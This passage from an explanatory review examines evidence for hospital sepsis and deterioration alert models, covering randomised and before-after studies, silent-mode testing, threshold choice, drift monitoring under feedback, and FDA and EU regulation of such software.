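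Four patients died with visible monitoring and seven without it. There were 21 transfers to intensive care with visible monitoring and 31 without it (adjusted risk ratio 0.69, interval 0.41 to 1.17). Heart injury, measured by troponin, was about equally common in both groups. The trial was far too small to show whether spending half an hour less with low oxygen prevents deaths. Outside the wards, the HeRO trial in premature babies remains the clearest randomised evidence that reading a continuous signal can reduce deaths.

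### Studies that compare before with after

Most evidence that record-trained models save lives comes from studies without random allocation. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis model used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Among 6,877 septic patients whom the model had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of about 19%. But every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it shows only that patients did better when staff responded promptly. That may be partly because staff respond faster to patients with clear symptoms, or on days when the department is quiet.

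Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, in two emergency departments in San Diego. After it went live, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends, a relative fall of 17%. The study had no comparison group of similar departments without the model, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. As with the HeRO score, the death rate could also have fallen because the alerts led doctors to find milder cases.

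A 2026 study of the Epic Deterioration Index covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. When a patient's score reached about 60, the software alerted the hospital's rapid response team, which has critical-care skills. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The teams saw 37.5% of the patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

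The odds of death fell by 24% in the crude figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so patients in the later period were probably less ill to begin with. Adjustment can remove only the differences that the record captures. If nurses began to record measurements more often, more patients with brief or mild abnormalities would cross 60, and the death rate among high-scoring patients would fall without any benefit from the alerts. The hospitals were also changing their whole record system. Becker's Hospital Review reported that their move to Epic was due to finish in October 2024, more than a year after they began validating the index.

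*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, posted in May 2026, reports even larger improvements with Epic's sepsis model. The researchers trained a separate model on 86,884 hospital encounters from before the alerts became visible, then used it to estimate what would have happened to 14,254 later patients without the alerts. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%. Long stays were also less common than expected, and antibiotic use was lower.

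That is a third fewer deaths among all inpatients, most of whom did not have sepsis, so a sepsis alert would have to prevent a very large share of sepsis deaths to achieve it. The later data may also be incomplete, because they average about 111 encounters a day, compared with about 195 in the earlier period. Unless the hospitals really were that much quieter, many patients are missing, likely including those still in hospital when the researchers collected the data. That group would include many of the sickest patients, and leaving them out would reduce both the deaths and the long stays recorded. Even with complete data, the method assumes that nothing else improved after August 2024.

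### The algorithm and the response

These results depend on how staff used the alerts as well as on the algorithms. In SCREEN, the same rule ran on every ward, but the wards differed in whether staff saw the alert, had to acknowledge it and had trained to respond. The trial therefore tested the alerts, the acknowledgement requirement and the training together, and a hospital that installs only the rule may not get the same result. The same problem arose before these systems. *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis* describes a hospital programme in which sepsis deaths fell by 12 percentage points after staff began using a screening score, but the programme had promoted particular treatments at the same time.

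Two randomised trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis show that an accurate alert may achieve little. In *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 10.4% of flagged patients died, compared with 1.2% of the others, so the software had clearly identified a high-risk group. But telling a nurse about the risk did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the alerts went directly to the rapid response team. Transfers to intensive care were still almost the same, at 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without, though with 571 patients the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

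The New Jersey hospitals also chose to alert the response team instead of the bedside nurse, and sent the alerts to the team's phones to make them harder to miss. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes rules that blocked alerts for patients who were already receiving intensive or comfort care, or whom the team had recently been called to see. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The study's design cannot confirm that, but the earlier comparison at Yale gives it some support. NEWS ranked patients better there than Epic's index did, so the same phone alerts might have worked at least as well with NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand.

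*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a Stanford study of the same index, came closer to isolating the effect of an alert. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. If the threshold is 65, a patient who scores 66 is about as ill as one who scores 64, but only the first sets off an alert. Any sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore likely to come from the alert and the response to it, which in this study was a joint review by the patient's nurse and doctor. The Hospitalist reports that the rate of escalations (calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it.

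That result applies only to patients near the threshold on four wards of one hospital, and it depends on what counts as a bad outcome. Stanford counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, while the New Jersey system was supposed to work through such calls. If the nurse and doctor at Stanford dealt with a problem themselves, they may have prevented a crisis or simply made the call unnecessary. Counting only deaths would distinguish these possibilities more clearly, but deaths are much rarer than calls.

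To isolate the effect of the algorithm, a trial has to change only the score and keep the response the same. Kim and colleagues designed a Korean trial, VITAL-MD, to do this. Four hospitals switched, one at a time and in random order, from their existing warning scores to DeepCARS, a deep-learning model that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. The same rapid response teams continued to review patients, with no extra staff and no new requirement to act. The researchers set each hospital's threshold so that DeepCARS would produce about as many alerts as the old system, so any fall in cardiac arrests is unlikely to result from the response teams doing more work.

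Several of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS. With only four hospitals, a new senior doctor or a staff shortage at one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the software. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the team expects its main results in 2027.

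## Proof before use and checks afterwards

Few hospitals can run a randomised trial before they switch on an alert, but any hospital can test the software on its own patients. It can do this in five steps:

1. Retrospective test: run the software on the hospital's own stored records or monitor traces.
2. Silent mode: run it on live data with the output hidden.
3. Threshold setting: use the silent results to choose a cut-off that staff can cope with.
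4. Limited launch: show the alerts on one or two wards.
5. Monitoring: keep checking the software for as long as it runs.

Each step can expose faults that the earlier ones miss:

| Step | Rule | Record-trained model | Sensor-driven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | A typing error in an age limit | Weights that suit only the developer's hospital | No advantage over a plain alarm on the same signal |
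| Silent mode | A condition that overlooks as-needed medicines | Inputs that staff enter too late | Loose sensors and dropped connections |
| Threshold setting | A cut-off that flags half the ward | A vendor's threshold that misses most local cases | A delay so short that brief, harmless dips set off the alarm |
| Limited launch | An alert sent to someone who cannot act on it | A score that staff do not know how to respond to | Nurses who visit less often because they trust the monitor |
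| Monitoring | A drug code that changed | New kinds of patients or treatments | A new sensor that reads differently |

### What silent mode adds

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in earlier testing but 0.50 in silent mode, which is no better than guessing. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data. Doctors did not see the faulty predictions, so no infant's treatment depended on them.

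*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models live, points out that silent mode can also reveal when developers chose their training patients using information that would not yet be available when the model runs. For example, a developer might train a model only on patients who stayed at least two days. Six hours after a patient arrives, nobody knows whether they will stay that long, so the live software has to score many people unlike those in the training data.

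*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial, so each team decides for itself how long the trial should last and what to measure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international group, Project CANAIRI, is writing guidelines. The group's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

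### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model silently for four weeks. It scores 2,000 patients, of whom 60 develop sepsis:

| Threshold | Patients flagged per day | Sepsis cases caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 9% |
| 30 | 10 | 39 of 60 (65%) | 14% |
| 40 | 5 | 27 of 60 (45%) | 19% |

If the sepsis nurses can review ten patients a day, the hospital has to either choose a cutoff of 30 and accept 21 missed cases, or hire more nurses. The vendor cannot make this choice because it depends on local staffing and on how the model ranks local patients.

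A limited launch then tests how staff respond to the alerts. The hospital can record how many alerts staff open, how long they take to reach the patient and what they do there. If the hospital introduces the alerts ward by ward in random order, as SCREEN did, the launch can also provide evidence about patient outcomes.

### How many hospitals and studies check

Many US hospitals now test their models, but a large minority do not. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives the share of hospitals using machine learning that said they had evaluated all or most of their models:

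| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |

In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals reported that they evaluated and monitored models after launch. A "yes" could mean anything from a year of silent testing to a few hours of checks in a spreadsheet. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions that at least required the evaluation to use the hospital's or health system's own data.

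In *How Well Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Perform in Clinical Settings?*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues found 32 studies of machine-learning decision support in clinical use, published between January 2016 and April 2021. Only 12 reported the system's performance in clinical use, which was generally worse than in validation. For example, the AUROC of a model for delirium fell from 0.91 to 0.86, and the accuracy of a system that recommended treatment for childhood cataracts fell from 97.6% to 70.8%. Few studies gave the same measure for both validation and clinical use, so the typical drop in performance is unknown.

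There is even less evidence about later stages. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in routine practice.

### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

Duke Health in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, for its own emergency department. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four emergency sites, so the model had learned patterns that were not specific to Duke, unlike the Boston model that lost much of its accuracy in Shanghai.

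The area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to the average precision reported at Salford, was much lower, at 0.177 to 0.252. On average, between one in six and one in four alerts would be right. That can still be far better than chance, because the area for a random score would equal the share of encounters with sepsis. As at Mass General Brigham, the many emergency patients with minor problems may also have raised the AUROC.

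The test was not fully independent because Sendak, first author on Duke's 2020 Sepsis Watch report, took part in it. Even after a good result on past encounters, Summa would still need to check that its live data arrive in time and that its staff can handle the alerts.

### A vendor's model for children

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers a model already in use at two children's emergency departments. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and staff met to decide whether the child had sepsis. The researchers found that the model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported. Their accuracy measure accounted for the local threshold and the timing of alerts, and this stricter counting may explain part of the gap. They also attribute the gap to differences in workflow, record-keeping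 and patients.

Care still became somewhat faster:

| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to antibiotics | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days, among sepsis cases | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Deaths from these cases per 100,000 visits | 16.8 | 15.7 |

Patients also received their first dose of intravenous fluid 16.7 minutes sooner (95% interval 1.5 to 31.8). The fall in time to antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance, and the fall in the death rate was not significant.

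The last row of the table is a reason to doubt the fall in deaths. Staff diagnosed sepsis in a larger share of visits after the launch, so they may only have found more mild cases, as with the HeRO score. Deaths per visit hardly changed, and extra mild cases do not affect that figure.

### Why a useful alert is hard to monitor

After launch, a model can lose accuracy because patients, treatments or data change. Developers call this drift. One common check compares predicted risks with outcomes. If a model predicts a sepsis risk of about 5% for each of 400 patients, roughly 20 of them should develop sepsis. If 40 do, its predictions have become too low.

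This check works in silent mode, but visible alerts change the outcomes. As in the Houston study of ESM v1, they may prevent some cases of sepsis and help to create others by prompting cultures and antibiotics. Ten invented patients show both effects:

| Patients | Alert? | True condition | Label if alerts are hidden | Label if alerts are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Infection that early treatment can stop | Sepsis | No sepsis |
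| 3 and 4 | Yes | Infection that damages organs despite treatment | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| 5 | Yes | Kidney failure from dehydration, no infection | No sepsis | Sepsis |
| 6 | No | Sepsis that staff notice unaided | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| 7 to 10 | No | Minor illness | No sepsis | No sepsis |

Patient 5 gets the label because the alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the failing kidneys supply the two-point rise in the SOFA score. The model's measured accuracy then depends on which effects are present:

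| | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts hidden | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Visible, with prevention only | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Visible, with extra cultures and antibiotics only | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Visible, with both | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The model raised the same five alerts every time. A hospital that saw its PPV fall from 80% to 40% might switch off a model whose alerts had just protected two patients. The two effects can also cancel out, so a steady PPV does not prove that the model is still sound.

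Retraining on such data can make a model worse. Duke's 2020 report, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, warned that updates to Sepsis Watch would have to account for this feedback. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. In another scenario, a hospital used a model for kidney injury and then built one for predicting death, which lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because the first model had changed the patients' outcomes.

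Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can look accurate while it harms patients. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die whatever doctors do, and they withhold treatment as a result, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction.

### Ways to monitor despite the feedback

One remedy is to compare only patients whom staff treated alike. The hospital could take everyone who received no antibiotics in the six hours after a score and check whether about 10% of those with a predicted risk of 10% developed sepsis. But staff who trust a good model will treat nearly everyone with a high score, leaving few untreated patients to compare. Those few may also differ from the treated patients in ways that staff did not record.

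Doctors can also review a random sample of charts, including those of patients without alerts. They would probably see that patient 5 had no infection, but they could not be sure about patients 1 and 2, because nobody can know what would have happened without treatment.

Hiding a small, random share of alerts would measure that directly, but it is hard to justify once a hospital believes the alerts save lives. A regression discontinuity, the design used at Stanford, hides no alerts. *DEPLOYR* suggests it for models that alert only above a threshold, but it measures the effect only for patients near that threshold. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past treatment decisions to estimate how patients would have fared under different ones. Its estimates depend on how well the records show why doctors chose each treatment.

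Checks on input data can reveal faults without measuring patient outcomes. If the share of patients with a recorded breathing rate drops overnight, or a wearable loses contact twice as often as last month, something has probably broken. These checks are the easiest to automate, but they cannot show whether the alerts still help.

### Where US law draws the line

US law does not treat all decision support as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the law exempts, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

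1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

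The fourth condition excludes urgent alerts because the FDA thinks staff are unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind them. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, which it expects to be worse under time pressure.

| System | Medical device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-allergy or drug-interaction alert | No, if the doctor can review its basis | It compares an order with known reference information |
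| Reminder about a routine blood test | No, on the same condition | The decision is not urgent |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | It gives a specific, time-critical warning |
| Deterioration alert from hourly oxygen and pulse readings | Yes | Repeated readings form a pattern, and the warning is time-critical |
| Low-pressure warning from an arterial trace | Yes | It processes a sensor signal |

The first four rows follow the FDA's examples, and the last follows from the first condition. Classification depends on what the software does, so a SIRS rule that sends sepsis alerts is classified the same way as a trained model that does so. The FDA's sepsis example makes no exception for simple methods, though a hospital could object that a nurse can check two SIRS signs in seconds but not hundreds of decision trees. The guidance is not legally binding, but the law it interprets is.

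The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. The agency now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A calculator of future heart risk can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the agency also moved its discussion of urgency from the third condition to the fourth. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

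Practice has not always matched the guidance. MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that hospitals were already using sepsis tools the FDA had not reviewed.

### The European Union

The European Union classes more decision support software as medical devices than the United States does. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses, whereas US law can exempt the same alerts. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted that year, places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires review by an outside body. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, or if the software monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. These requirements apply to both rule-based software and trained models.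 The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements on data quality and human oversight for AI devices that need outside review.

### The evidence for Sepsis ImmunoScore

In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, as the first device of its kind. The software gives one score per order and does not monitor patients continuously. A doctor must already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, so the score can help confirm or weaken that suspicion but cannot raise it in the first place.

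Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a transcript of the FDA's decision summary, describes a validation study of 746 patients at three hospitals that had supplied no training patients. Three doctors judged from each patient's full record whether sepsis had occurred. The AUROC was 0.81 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.86), above the goal of 0.75. The share of patients with sepsis rose with each risk category:

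| Category | Patients | With sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3.0%) |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (12.7%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (36.6%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (69.7%) |

The FDA raised a concern about the seven septic patients in the low category, because a low score could delay treatment. None of them died, and one went to intensive care within 24 hours.

The study used stored data. Hospitals do not routinely measure procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, so a reference laboratory measured these two inputs in frozen blood samples. The study therefore could not show how often these results would arrive in time on a ward. In use, the software waits up to three and a half hours for missing tests and gives no result if they are still missing.

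### The evidence for Bayesian Health's monitor

On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis monitor from Bayesian Health, which announced the decision on 12 May. The device checks every adult patient continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It uses 115 inputs from the record, including medicines, procedures and requests for specialist advice. Bayesian Health used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, in this case ImmunoScore.

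The summary released by the FDA (2026) covers 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, 233 of them with sepsis. The device flagged 185 of the 233 (79.4%, 95% interval 74.2% to 84.6%) and left 89.5% of the other encounters unflagged. The company had set a goal for the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 80% for both rates. The device met this goal only for patients without sepsis. The FDA cleared the device based on the evidence as a whole, including the accuracy of individual flags.

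Of 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct, or nearly eight false flags for every true one. Counting each encounter once gives a PPV of about 19%. The company's announcement, in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, instead quotes the 2022 research on TREWS:

| | Announcement | FDA summary |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 764,707 | 7,732 |
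| Sensitivity | 82% | 79.4% |
| Correct alerts | 1 in 3, confirmed by physicians | About 1 in 9 flags |

The two figures for correct alerts measure different things. One counts alerts that doctors confirmed by judging the patient at the time. For the other, from the FDA study, doctors reviewed the records later, and a flag on a septic patient counted as false if it came too far from the onset of sepsis. A hospital estimating its workload should start with the FDA figure, which counts every flag.

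The announcement also describes the device as the first cleared product to flag sepsis before doctors suspect it. The device can do this because it does not need a blood culture order, but the FDA summary does not report how often it does so or how far ahead of clinicians it is. A flag could count as correct even if it came after sepsis began. Because the inputs include treatments and requests for advice, some correct flags may have followed a doctor's suspicion, as many of ESM v1's did.

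Both authorisations rest on clinical validity, and neither required proof that patients do better. The FDA (2024) order that created this class of device requires companies to test on representative patients, keep training and test data separate, and study the effect of missing inputs. They must also monitor accuracy in real use, look for the causes of any change and tell users how the device is performing. Bayesian Health's plan covers both encounters and single flags, so the company will have to distinguish drift from the effects of early treatment. The FDA database lists no predetermined change control plan for the device, so the company has no advance permission to make specified algorithm updates without a new submission.
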